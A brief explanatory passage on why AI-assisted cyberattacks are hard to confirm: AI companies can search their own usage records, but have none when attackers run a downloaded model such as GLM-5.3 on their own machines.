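The best evidence that an attacker used AI often comes from the AI company, which can search its records for customers who used its model in an attack. The company has no such records when attackers run a downloaded model such as GLM-5.3 on their own computers. Confirmed cases may therefore stay rare even if AI-assisted attacks become common.
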